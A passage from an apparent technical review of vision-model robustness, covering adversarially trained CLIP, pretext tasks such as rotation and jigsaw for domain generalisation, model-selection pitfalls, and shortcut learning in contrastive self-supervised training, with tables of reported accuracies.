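The gain depends on network size, though. With the smaller ViT-S/16, AEMIM gained 1.1 points on sketches and 0.5 on ImageNet-R, lost 0.2 on ImageNet-A, and did not change the corruption error. Pre-training and fine-tuning also used the same ImageNet images, so these results do not show whether the benefit would carry over to a new task.

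Masked-language models such as BERT are trained on a similar pretext task, and an attack could perturb the vectors that represent the visible words. Yi and colleagues did not test this in their BERT experiments, because they attacked the model only during fine-tuning.

### ΔCLIP: adversarial training on web-scale data

CLIP learns to match images with their captions. Captions carry information that pretext tasks do not, but they come from the web and do not assign images to a fixed set of classes. For a batch of $n$ image–caption pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the features of image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss is

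$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1n\sum_i\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(s_{ki}/\tau)}\right].$$

The first term rewards choosing the right caption for an image, and the second rewards choosing the right image for a caption. Wang and colleagues first train the text encoder on clean data, then keep it frozen. To make the training adversarial, they perturb the images to raise the loss, so that the images seem to match the wrong captions, and train the image encoder to match the perturbed images to the right ones.

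Wang and colleagues trained the resulting model, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images, using the original captions half the time and synthetic ones the other half. To reduce computation, they did nearly 90% of the training on images of 112 × 112 pixels with two attack steps. They then moved to 224 and finally 336 pixels, with three and four steps. Training still took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

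ΔCLIP can classify images without fine-tuning or a new head by comparing an image with captions containing the class names and picking the closest caption. The table compares it with two ordinary models, OpenAI's CLIP and its open-source version, OpenCLIP. The attack has a budget of 4/255.

| Dataset | OpenAI CLIP, clean | OpenCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
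| ImageNet | 76.6% | 72.8% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 46.5% | 46.1% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1% | 84.9% | 91.3% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0% | 59.6% | 68.3% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 59.9% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

ΔCLIP resists attack better than earlier CLIP models. OpenAI's model scores 0% under the same attack on all five datasets, and the best ImageNet result from adding robustness to an already trained CLIP model was 42.5%. ΔCLIP also keeps much of its resistance on sketches and other renditions, so adversarial robustness can carry over to shifted images when pre-training is broad enough. But it carried over poorly to EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, where ΔCLIP reached 37.8% on clean images and 5.0% under attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

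The results on clean shifted images don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. ΔCLIP is larger than the other two networks and learned from different data, and Wang and colleagues do not compare it with an identical model trained without attacks. Its advantage on sketches could come entirely from size or data. Adversarial training probably lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet images by more than the 1.8 points separating ΔCLIP from OpenAI's model, since a larger network trained on more data would normally be more accurate.

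Results on ObjectNet show that such comparisons can mislead. ΔCLIP's accuracy there is 85% of its ImageNet accuracy, compared with 94% for OpenAI's model and 82% for OpenCLIP. OpenAI's model and OpenCLIP had no adversarial training, yet they differ from each other more than ΔCLIP differs from OpenCLIP. The gap between ΔCLIP and OpenAI's model may therefore not reflect the reliance on spurious features that Moayeri and colleagues described.

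Wang and colleagues also used ΔCLIP as the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. They first trained LLaVA on clean images with the encoder frozen. On VQAv2, a standard set of such questions, LLaVA with ΔCLIP scored 74.8% on clean images and 59.6% under attack. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, it scored 71.5% and 0.3%. Training LLaVA adversarially as well raised accuracy under attack to as much as 64.9% with ΔCLIP, but the model collapsed with ordinary CLIP, which had not been adversarially pre-trained.

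## Do pretext tasks such as rotation prediction help on unseen domains?

Pretext tasks can raise accuracy on unseen domains, but the evidence is better for adding them to training with labels than for replacing labels with them in pre-training. Albuquerque, Naik and colleagues (2020) make the main case for replacing labels in *Improving out-of-distribution generalization via multi-task self-supervised pretraining*. Their network, pre-trained on three pretext tasks, beat one pre-trained with labels by two points on PACS. But they chose each network by its accuracy on the test domain, and other researchers got much better results from pre-training with labels. None of this pre-training involves attacks, unlike the adversarial versions of the same tasks.

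### What each task should make a network notice

Rotation prediction should favour shape over texture. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a zebra. Its stripes may be enough to identify it, but they look much the same upside down, so a model cannot use them to work out the angle of rotation.

A jigsaw puzzle on a 3 × 3 grid has 9! = 362,880 possible arrangements, so researchers train the network to recognise only a small set of very different ones. They aim to teach the network how the parts of an object fit together.

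DeepCluster leaves the image intact. At the start of each pass through the data, a clustering algorithm groups the images by their current features, and the group numbers become the labels for that pass. The groups change between passes as the features change. Albuquerque and colleagues used 10,000 groups. Fixed edge filters at the network's input remove colour, which pushes the network to rely on edges and shapes.

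Albuquerque and colleagues added their own task, based on Gabor filters, which respond to edges and textures that run in a particular direction. A program applies filters in seven directions and converts the result into a black-and-white map of edges, which the network has to reproduce from the original image. They expected the task to preserve low-level information that DeepCluster might miss.

### Pre-training on several tasks

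Albuquerque and colleagues pre-trained AlexNet, already an old network in 2020, on ImageNet without the labels. They combined pretext tasks either by averaging their losses or by training on one task until it converged and then switching to another. They then fine-tuned the whole network on three labelled domains and tested it on the fourth.

Besides PACS, they used VLCS, which combines four photograph collections that share five classes (PASCAL VOC, LabelMe, Caltech and SUN). The table gives accuracy on each PACS domain and the average for each benchmark.

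| Pre-training | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | PACS average | VLCS average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70.12% | 45.21% | 53.58% | 53.50% | 55.60% | 59.86% |
| Rotation | 80.96% | 54.20% | 65.10% | 63.76% | 66.00% | 67.60% |
| Gabor | 77.66% | 47.71% | 58.62% | 55.61% | 59.90% | 62.73% |
| DeepCluster | 79.88% | 54.74% | 62.29% | 44.18% | 60.27% | 68.20% |
| Rotation + Gabor | 82.28% | 56.01% | 65.61% | 60.45% | 66.08% | 67.72% |
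| Rotation + DeepCluster | 85.99% | 62.65% | 62.97% | 60.73% | 68.08% | 69.78% |
| All three | 84.31% | 61.67% | 67.41% | 63.91% | 69.32% | 67.67% |
| ImageNet labels | 87.19% | 61.67% | 64.85% | 55.61% | 67.33% | 70.69% |

The three-task network beats pre-training with labels on PACS only because of sketches, where it leads by 8.3 points. Over the other three domains it averages 71.1%, compared with 71.2% for pre-training with labels. Rotation alone produces nearly all of the gain on sketches. DeepCluster alone does worse on sketches than no pre-training.

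On VLCS, pre-training with labels gave the best average accuracy, but rotation pre-training did better on the LabelMe domain, with 66.1% against 60.7%. Objects in LabelMe are often small and surrounded by distracting ones. Both results fit Albuquerque and colleagues' view that pretext tasks help most when the test domain looks least like ImageNet.

Getting better at a pretext task did not necessarily produce better features. The network trained only on rotation predicted the angle correctly 90.2% of the time, while the three-task network was correct 79.9% of the time but did better on PACS. Combining tasks may not fully explain this improvement, because the combinations with DeepCluster started from a network that its developers had already trained, so they had more training in total than rotation alone. The networks trained only on rotation, Gabor filters or both also had fewer filters in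 their first two blocks.

Albuquerque and colleagues also published heatmaps in which the three-task network focused on heads, ears and windows, while the network pre-trained with labels often focused on the background. They took these examples from images that only the three-task network classified correctly, so the heatmaps can illustrate how it succeeded but not how often either network focused on the object.

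### Choosing a model when the test domain is unseen

Researchers normally choose settings and decide when to stop training by measuring accuracy on held-back data that resemble the test data. In domain generalisation they have no such data, because the test domain is supposed to be unknown. Albuquerque and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and reported each network's best accuracy on the test domain. If accuracy fluctuated around 60% with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 100 independent measurements would be about 65%. Successive epochs are not independent, so the inflation is probably smaller, but reporting the best epoch still favours the method whose accuracy fluctuates most.

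In a supplement, they also chose networks by accuracy on the training domains. The average for rotation plus DeepCluster on VLCS then fell from 69.78% to 66.90%. The three-task network scored 84.31%, 61.67%, 67.41% and 57.47% on the four PACS domains, an average of 67.72%. The supplement prints the average as 65.18%, probably a misprint, since the same table gives that figure as another method's score on sketches. The corrected average is slightly above the 67.24% that another research group had reported for pre-training with labels under the same selection rule, but the two groups used different architectures and training budgets, so the results are not directly comparable.

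The corrected average may still be too high. Only the sketch score changed, while the other three match the test-selected scores to two decimal places. These matches would require the epoch with the best training-domain accuracy to also have the best test accuracy for three of the four domains, which did not happen for any domain in VLCS.

The sketch result is more reliable. Even with the fairer rule, the three-task network's 57.47% is higher than the 55.61% that label pre-training reached at its best epoch on the test domain. The three-task network therefore leads on sketches by at least 1.86 points, though the original estimate of 8.3 may be much too high.

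The problem affects the whole field. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks with nine algorithms on seven datasets. They compared three ways of choosing a model:

- **Training-domain validation.** Hold back some images from every training domain and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them.
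- **Leave-one-domain-out.** Exclude each training domain in turn, choose the settings that work best on the excluded domains, then retrain on all of them.
- **Test-domain validation.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-domain validation a valid benchmark. They limited it to 20 hyperparameter settings per algorithm and to the final version of each network, whereas Albuquerque and colleagues could choose the network from any epoch. The table shows how much the selection rule matters for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

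| Selection rule | PACS, ordinary | PACS, IRM | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training-domain validation | 85.7% | 84.4% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 83.3% | 82.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 87.1% | 84.6% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Changing only the rule for selecting a model shifts the accuracy of ordinary training on PACS by up to 3.8 points, nearly twice the gain that Albuquerque and colleagues reported. On Colored MNIST, IRM has a large lead over ordinary training only when researchers can use the test domain to select the model, which gives 70.2% for IRM and 58.5% for ordinary training. The comparison of domain-wise adversarial training (DAT) with IRM contains the same two figures, so DAT's 68.4% on that dataset probably depends on the test domain as well.

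Averaged over DomainBed's seven datasets, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the model-selection rules. The first release of DomainBed did not include pretext tasks, so this result doesn't show that they fail. But a gain of one or two points is weak evidence without a strong baseline and a stated selection rule.

### Adding invariant risk minimisation

Albuquerque and colleagues also fine-tuned their pre-trained networks with IRM. On PACS, the three-task network averaged 65.86%, compared with 60.44% for the network pre-trained with labels. On VLCS, the network pre-trained with rotation prediction and DeepCluster averaged 68.46%, compared with 67.76% for the one pre-trained with labels. The researchers conclude that self-supervised pre-training combines well with other methods for domain generalisation.

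But IRM lowered all of these averages compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The drop on PACS was 3.5 points for the three-task network and 6.9 for the network pre-trained with labels. The experiment therefore shows only that IRM did less harm to features from pretext tasks. Albuquerque and colleagues copied their IRM settings from experiments on Colored MNIST and suggest that a wider search would help.

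### How strong is pre-training with labels?

In *Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains*, Bucci, D'Innocente and colleagues (2020) also pre-trained AlexNet on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on PACS, but reached a different conclusion. They tried rotation and jigsaw both as replacements for labels in pre-training and as additional tasks during fine-tuning.

| Pre-training | Extra task in fine-tuning | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
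|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jigsaw | None | 64.23% | 38.93% | 53.75% | 49.00% | 51.48% |
| Rotation | None | 72.91% | 52.08% | 59.24% | 56.54% | 60.19% |
| ImageNet labels | None | 89.68% | 66.50% | 69.65% | 61.42% | 71.81% |
| ImageNet labels | Jigsaw | 89.64% | 67.79% | 70.79% | 64.01% | 73.05% |
| ImageNet labels | Rotation | 89.17% | 69.43% | 69.40% | 65.20% | 73.30% |

Pre-training with labels beats rotation by 11.6 points in the experiments of Bucci and colleagues, compared with 1.3 points in those of Albuquerque and colleagues. Selection on the test domain may have raised Albuquerque and colleagues' rotation score, but it cannot explain why their score for label pre-training was 4.5 points lower than Bucci and colleagues' score. A more likely reason is that they kept only AlexNet's convolutional layers and put a single new layer on top. Bucci and colleagues replaced only the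 last layer, so their network also kept two fully connected layers trained with ImageNet labels.

In both studies, pretext pre-training does best relative to label pre-training on sketches. In the table above, rotation pre-training trails label pre-training by 4.9 points on sketches and by 10 to 17 points on the other domains. Bucci and colleagues also tested networks that process each jigsaw tile separately. With these networks, jigsaw pre-training reached 54.9% to 58.0% on sketches, compared with 45.7% for label pre-training, but it was at least 12 points worse on photos. Rotation and jigsaw pre-training thus seem to produce features that depend less on photographic detail but carry less information about classes, and this loss usually outweighs the benefit.

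### Solving puzzles while learning to classify

Adding a pretext task to supervised training avoids that loss, because the labels still teach the network about classes. *Domain Generalization by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (Carlucci, D'Innocente and colleagues, 2019) introduced JiGen, the best-known method of this kind. JiGen starts from a network pre-trained on ImageNet with labels.

1. Take labelled images from the training domains and make shuffled copies, using 30 possible arrangements of a 3 × 3 grid.
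2. Pass both versions through the same feature extractor, which has two heads.
3. Train one head to classify the object, using only the unshuffled images.
4. Train the other head to identify the arrangement, including the correct one.
5. At test time, discard the jigsaw head.

If $x$ is an ordinary image with class $y$, and $z$ is an image with its tiles in arrangement $p$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_c,\theta_p}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal L_c\big(h(x\mid\theta_f,\theta_c),y\big)+\alpha\sum_{(z,p)}\mathcal L_p\big(h(z\mid\theta_f,\theta_p),p\big).$$

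Both losses train the feature extractor's weights $\theta_f$, and $\alpha$ scales the jigsaw loss. The proportion of shuffled images also matters, because if every image is in the correct order, the jigsaw head can always give the same answer and the feature extractor learns nothing from the task.

With AlexNet, JiGen raised average accuracy on PACS from 71.52% to 73.38%. Most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 65.2%, while accuracy on photos fell by one point. With ResNet-18, the PACS average rose from 79.05% to 80.51%. The gains were smaller on VLCS (72.66% to 73.19%) and on Office-Home (60.51% to 61.20%), which has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles.

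Carlucci and colleagues chose the loss weights on held-out images from the training domains, so their result is better evidence than a score selected on the test domain. The improvement is still modest. Accuracy varied by 1.5 points as the number of jigsaw arrangements went from 5 to 1,000, though it almost always stayed above the baseline. Moving from AlexNet to ResNet-18 added 7.5 points without any pretext task, and DomainBed's ResNet-50, with strong data augmentation, reached 85.7% with ordinary training. It is unclear how much the jigsaw task would add to a baseline that strong.

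It is also unclear which task is best. Carlucci and colleagues found that adding rotation as an extra task helped less than adding jigsaw. Rotation averaged 72.13%, and they suggested that orientation matters less in cartoons and sketches. A year later, Bucci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on JiGen, found rotation slightly ahead, including on sketches. Results are also mixed in *domain adaptation*, where the network also trains on unlabelled images from the test domain. *A simple baseline for domain adaptation using rotation prediction* (2019) reports that jigsaw did not perform well in place of rotation when there was one training domain and one test domain. But JiGen reached about 86% on PACS when it used unlabelled test-domain images from the start, along with a loss that rewards confident predictions. That gain is much larger than in domain generalisation, but the test domain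 is no longer unseen.

Training on an extra task can also improve accuracy on corrupted images. Hendrycks and colleagues added a rotation head to a Wide ResNet and trained it together with the classifier on CIFAR-10, with no separate pre-training. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 72.3% to 76.9%, while clean accuracy rose only from 94.7% to 95.5%. Accuracy improved by more than 11 points each on Gaussian noise and glass blur, and got slightly worse only on JPEG compression. It rose by 8.9 points on low-contrast images, whereas adversarial training sharply reduced it on such images in experiments by Yi and colleagues. The two methods may therefore complement each other. Adding rotation prediction to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 44.8% to 50.4%.

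### Training on images that belong to no class

Some methods use images from outside the training distribution and teach the network not to assign them to any class. Outlier Exposure uses real photographs of other things and teaches the network to give every class the same probability for them.

Hendrycks and colleagues combined Outlier Exposure, which trains a detector on outlier images, with geometric pretext tasks. They treated each CIFAR-10 class in turn as normal and tested how well a detector separated it from the other nine. They measured AUROC, the probability that the detector gives an out-of-distribution (OOD) image a higher anomaly score than a normal one, so guessing scores 50%. The average was 87.3% for a supervised detector with Outlier Exposure, 90.1% for a network that predicted rotations and shifts, and 95.6% for the combination. These results concern detection, so they do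 not show that training on outliers improves accuracy on OOD images.

Another way to make OOD images is to damage the training images. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021), Qin, Zhang and colleagues cut images into patches, then shuffled the patches, rotated each one separately, or covered the centre of the image with patches from its edge. People often could no longer recognise the object, but vision transformers still classified many of these images correctly and with high confidence. The networks must have used local patterns that survive the damage.

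The patterns a network learns from shuffled images work poorly under distribution shift. Qin and colleagues trained a vision transformer only on shuffled images and tested it on normal ones. Its ImageNet accuracy was 79.1%, about five points below that of a normally trained network. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other renditions, the gap was 17 points.

They therefore used the damaged images as negative examples. For a damaged image $\tilde x$ and $K$ classes, one version of the method adds the loss

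$$-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(\tilde x),$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The loss is lowest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, predicting 99% and 1% costs 2.31, while predicting 50% for each costs 0.69. A network that recognises dogs by a patch of fur pays this penalty whenever the fur appears in a scrambled image, so it has a reason to use the arrangement of parts as well.

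Qin and colleagues applied the loss in both pre-training and fine-tuning. For ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, with patch rotation as the damage, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 52.4% on ImageNet-C and from 20.3% to 21.4% on ImageNet-R. It rose by 0.6 points on ordinary ImageNet images and by 0.3 on ImageNet-A. The gains are small, but they cover both corruption and domain shift. The method trains the network to stop classifying scrambled images, whereas JiGen trains it to work out how they were scrambled.

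### When a task teaches the wrong thing

Each of these tasks makes an assumption about what will stay the same in the test domain. Rotation prediction needs features that change when the image turns, because the rotation head uses them to tell the angles apart. If the test images are rotated, a classifier trained on upright objects receives unfamiliar features. In that case, training the classifier on rotated images with their original class labels would be better, because it teaches the classifier to ignore rotation. PACS, VLCS and CIFAR-10-C do not test this, because none of them uses rotation as the shift.

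Rotation prediction needs images with a normal way up. A microscope slide of cells looks equally plausible at every angle, so the network can do little better than guess and may learn nothing useful.

The other tasks have similar limits. DeepCluster's edge filters discard colour, which would help if colour were a spurious feature but would make it harder to tell ripe fruit from unripe. Treating shuffled patches as belonging to no class makes sense for animals, whose parts have a fixed arrangement, but not for materials such as gravel or wool, which remain recognisable when shuffled.

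A pretext task may also train a network to rely on the background. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph and grass at the bottom, so the network can often predict the rotation without looking at the animal between them. Good results on sketches may therefore not carry over to correlation shift, which PACS hardly tests.

### Tasks that combine video and sound

More recent pretext tasks use several kinds of input at once. *Towards Multimodal Open-Set Domain Generalization and Adaptation through Self-supervision* (Dong, Chatzi and Fink, 2024) studies action recognition when the test domain may also contain actions absent from training. The network has to classify the known actions and label the others "unknown". The paper's method, MOOSA, has two pretext tasks, which are trained alongside the classifier as in JiGen.

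In the first task, masked cross-modal translation, the network computes a feature vector for each input type, such as video and audio. The program sets a random share of one vector's values to zero, and a small network predicts the other vector from what remains. If $E^i$ and $E^j$ are the two vectors, the loss for that pair is

$$\big\|\mathrm{MLP}_{i\to j}\big(\mathrm{Mask}(E^i)\big)-E^j\big\|_2^2.$$

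For example, the network might have to predict the features of a chopping sound from part of the video features. Dong and colleagues expect this to teach the network what known actions normally look and sound like, which should make unknown actions easier to detect.

The second task is a jigsaw puzzle made of features instead of image tiles. The program cuts each feature vector into equal parts, shuffles the parts from all input types together, and trains a classifier to identify the arrangement. With video and audio vectors cut in half, there are four parts and 4! = 24 arrangements. Dong and colleagues expect this task to help mainly with generalisation to new domains.

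In tests on EPIC-Kitchens, which contains videos of kitchen activities, and HAC, which shows actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters, MOOSA worked both with and without unknown classes. The feature jigsaw may have a weakness that the image version lacks, because each part of a vector always comes from the same hidden units. A classifier might recognise each part by its typical range of values and solve the puzzle without learning how sound and picture relate.

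## Does modern self-supervised pre-training avoid shortcuts or learn its own?

Self-supervised pre-training avoids some shortcuts that come from labels, but it can learn others from the way it compares images. Most methods now match altered views of an image or fill in masked patches, instead of hand-designed tasks such as predicting rotation. The resulting features can retain information about an object that a supervised network would lose, but a classifier trained on biased data may still not use it. Researchers have also changed the training to resist particular shifts, and most of the gains they report are on those shifts.

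### What the features retain

When one cue is enough to predict the label, training with labels doesn't push a network to learn a second. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) argue that a network trained without labels has to describe the image itself, so it should learn both cues. They compared a supervised network with three self-supervised methods that match views (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and four autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it. For each dataset, they trained all the methods on the same images.

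Two of the datasets are synthetic. Each MNIST-CIFAR image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, a 0 always goes with a car and a 1 with a plane, but in the shifted data the pairing is random and the classifier has to identify the photograph. In CdSprites, colour predicts shape perfectly in training and not at all in the shifted data. The other two are realistic. Camelyon17 contains tissue scans from different hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images from different continents.

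Shi and colleagues froze the features and trained the linear head on a small labelled sample of *shifted* data. For the realistic datasets, they used 10% of the original test set for training and tested on the rest. They also reported the gain in accuracy over a head trained on the original data. Each cell below gives the figure for the head trained on shifted data, followed by the figure for the head trained on the original data.

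| Dataset | Autoencoders | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST-CIFAR, photograph | 79.9% / 50.6% | 86.1% / 51.3% | 51.5% / 50.7% |
| CdSprites, shape | 52.5% / 33.4% | 82.7% / 33.4% | 44.0% / 33.3% |
| Camelyon17 | 86.9% / 55.2% | 89.8% / 81.0% | 86.8% / 79.4% |
| FMoW, worst group | 22.8% / 15.5% | 29.6% / 22.3% | 35.6% / 28.7% |

On the synthetic datasets, the self-supervised features clearly retained information that the supervised network had lost. But with the original head, every method performed at about chance (50% on MNIST-CIFAR and 33% on CdSprites), so self-supervised features gave no advantage when only the biased data was available.

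The supervised network lost this information only when the shortcut was perfect. When the correlation between colour and shape was 0.75 or lower, a retrained head could identify every shape from either supervised or self-supervised features. Most real correlations are imperfect, including the 95% match between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds.

Results on the realistic datasets are mixed. Self-supervised features were three points more accurate than supervised ones on Camelyon17 and six points less accurate on FMoW. Shi and colleagues stress that self-supervised features lost less accuracy under shift, falling 9.1 points on FMoW compared with 37.7 for supervised features. However, those figures imply a starting accuracy of about 39% for self-supervised features and 73% for supervised ones, so the supervised features were more accurate both before and after the shift.

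Shi and colleagues then selected training images so that the hospital or continent fully predicted the label. Self-supervised features now scored 7.5 points higher than supervised ones on Camelyon17 (80.9% against 73.4%) and about one point higher on FMoW. This supports their argument in cases of extreme correlation, although the supervised result on Camelyon17 varied by about six points between runs.

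### How matching views can teach the background

Contrastive learning uses no labels, but the background can still be a shortcut because two crops of one photograph usually share it. Suppose a batch contains a cow on grass, a camel on sand, a penguin on snow and a duck on water. A network that encodes only the background gives matching views a similarity of 1 and all other pairs a similarity of 0. At a temperature of 0.5, it picks the right match with probability $e^2/(e^2+3)=71\%$, for a loss of 0.34. A network that encodes only the animal has the same loss, so training doesn't favor the animal over the background.

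The contents of the batch can change this:

| Batch | Loss, background only | Loss, animal only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four animals on four backgrounds | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Four animals, all on grass | 1.39 | 0.34 |
| Four cows on four backgrounds | 0.34 | 1.39 |

The images in the second batch all share a background, so the model can't use it to distinguish them, and training favours features of the animal. The third batch favours features of the background, because contrastive learning penalises similar features for two different cows.

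Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved general versions of these results in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* They assumed that each feature is spread evenly over a sphere and that the number of comparison images is unlimited. Under these assumptions, a network can minimise the loss while ignoring a given feature or while distinguishing all its values. If every image in a comparison has the same value of a feature, any network that minimises the loss must ignore that feature.

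They also trained 33 networks with SimCLR on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Networks with a lower contrastive loss tended to encode colour better but shape and texture worse. In a similar test with digits pasted over photographs, networks with a lower loss tended to recognise the digit better and the object worse. Making the images in each comparison harder to tell apart improved how well the networks encoded shape and texture, but they encoded colour less well.

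Shi and colleagues suggest that Robinson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because they did not allow for a biased head. That cannot explain the results of the test with digits, because it paired digits and photographs at random, which left no correlation for the head to learn. The two sets of results are still compatible, because contrastive learning can weaken a difficult feature and still retain more of it than a supervised network whose task does not require it.

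As a remedy, Robinson and colleagues apply adversarial training to the feature vectors instead of the pixels. For features of length 1, the worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the similarity between matching views by $\varepsilon$ and raises the similarity to every other image by $\varepsilon$. A formula gives this perturbation directly, so PGD is unnecessary. The network then has to separate matching views from other images by a wider margin, which encourages it to use more than one cue. Robinson and colleagues report less suppression of features and better results on photographs and medical images.

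### Cues that people cannot see

Two views of a photograph also share traces of the camera and of JPEG compression. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) shows that these traces can act as shortcuts in training with labels or captions, because people photograph different subjects in different ways. Football pictures, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. When the researchers tied JPEG settings more closely to ImageNet classes, supervised networks relied more on the compression and became less accurate on the original test images.

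The DINO family of self-supervised networks, which learn by matching views of the same image, is less sensitive to these traces but still encodes them. Stojnić and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity to the absence of labels, and the remaining sensitivity to the traces helping the networks match views. They did not test this by varying the traces in self-supervised training, and the image alterations used in training could also explain the lower sensitivity. Adding colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion, all of which DINOv2 uses, made a *supervised* ResNet-50 much less sensitive too.

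These alterations also raised the supervised network's accuracy under several shifts, from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C, from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. Some of that gain may be unrelated to camera traces, since training on greyscale images could directly help a network recognise sketches.

### Choosing batches that make the background useless

Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, try to construct batches like the one in which all four animals stand on grass. In their causal model, one view of an image is the anchor, $x^{\text{label}}$, which plays the role of a label. The other view, $x^+$, depends on the anchor and on an unobserved spurious variable $s$, such as background or style:

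$$x^+=F(s,x^{\text{label}})+\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is noise. For a masked autoencoder, the anchor is the full image and $x^+$ is the masked one. The function $F$ stays fixed, but the relation between $s$ and the anchor can vary from batch to batch. Qiang and colleagues want batches from a *post-intervention distribution*, in which the two are independent:

$$p^{\text{PI}}(x^+,x^{\text{label}},s)=p(x^+\mid x^{\text{label}},s)\,p(x^{\text{label}})\,p(s).$$

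Knowing the background then doesn't help identify the anchor. By their theorem, a network that fits this distribution perfectly has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all distributions the causal model allows.

The proof first shows that this network never does worse than guessing among the $m$ anchors, which gives a loss of $\log m$. It then *assumes* that any network fitted to a distribution where $s$ and the anchor are dependent does worse than guessing on some distribution. The guarantee is therefore weak. With four anchors, it allows a loss of 1.39, which is also the background-only network's loss when all four animals stand on grass. It applies to the loss on matching views and does not directly bound a classifier's errors on a new task.

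The theorem also requires $s$ and the anchor to stay independent once $x^+$ is known. Two independent causes often become dependent when we observe their joint effect. For example, if a brown patch could be either a cow or bare soil, learning that the ground is covered in snow makes a cow more likely. This condition rules out views with that kind of ambiguity.

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that describes data by hidden variables, and use it to estimate $s$ for every pair of views.
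2. For each estimate, calculate the probability of every anchor given $s$. This list of probabilities is the propensity score:

$$p(x_j^{\text{label}}\mid s)=\frac{p(s\mid x_j^{\text{label}})}{\sum_i p(s\mid x_i^{\text{label}})}.$$

3. Choose one pair at random and fill the batch with the pairs whose scores are closest to its score.
4. Train SimCLR, a masked autoencoder or another method on the batch as usual.

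Suppose two photographs show grass and two show sand, and the model gives grass a probability of 0.9 for the first two and 0.1 for the others. The score for grass is then (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05), and the score for sand is (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45). Matching these scores therefore groups photographs with similar backgrounds.

Qiang and colleagues claim that perfect matching makes $s$ and the anchor independent within a batch. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it concludes that the two are related in the batch just as they are in the original data. Their informal argument, that $s$ gives no further information about the anchor among pairs with identical scores, is sounder. But real batches contain only the closest matches, whose scores may not be identical.

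They also acknowledge that they have not proved the autoencoder finds the spurious variable; they rely on a strong assumption about its distribution. If the autoencoder's $s$ described the species instead, the algorithm would fill batches with images of cows, and contrastive training would discourage features that cows share.

The table compares ordinary and matched batches on the tests that involve a shift. The Office-Home figures are averages over 12 pairs of training and test domains.

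| Test | SimCLR | SimCLR, matched | MAE | MAE, matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, average | 76.2% | 78.0% | 74.9% | 77.2% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 19.2% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 22.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 12.7% | 23.5% | 15.1% | 24.9% |
| PACS, unseen paintings | 74.3% | 79.2% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 65.1% | 68.0% | – | – |

These gains cover both correlation shift and domain shift, which is unusual, though Qiang and colleagues did not test corruption. On Waterbirds, accuracy improved more in the worst group than on average, as one would expect if the network relied less on the background. But worst-group accuracy was still only 24.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two kinds of bird, so the classifier must still follow the background much of the time. Part of the gain may also come from better features in general, because SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy on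 ordinary ImageNet images rose by about three points.

### Starting with coarse or clean images

*Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?* (2023) found that self-supervised features from several families of methods also become less accurate as corruption gets more severe. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this drop in accuracy by changing the order in which DINOv2 receives information. DINOv2 trains a student network to match a teacher network's outputs for other crops of the same image.

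For the first 75% of training, FastDINOv2 shrinks the larger crops from 224 × 224 pixels to 112 × 112, which removes fine detail and leaves broad shapes. It then trains at full resolution and adds Gaussian noise to a random square patch of each image. Zhang and colleagues tested a small vision transformer on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, using a linear probe trained on clean images. The table groups the 19 corruptions by the frequencies they mainly affect.

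| Corruptions | DINOv2 | Coarse images first | Coarse images first, plus noise patches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low frequency (brightness, contrast, fog, frost) | 53.4% | 55.1% | 55.9% |
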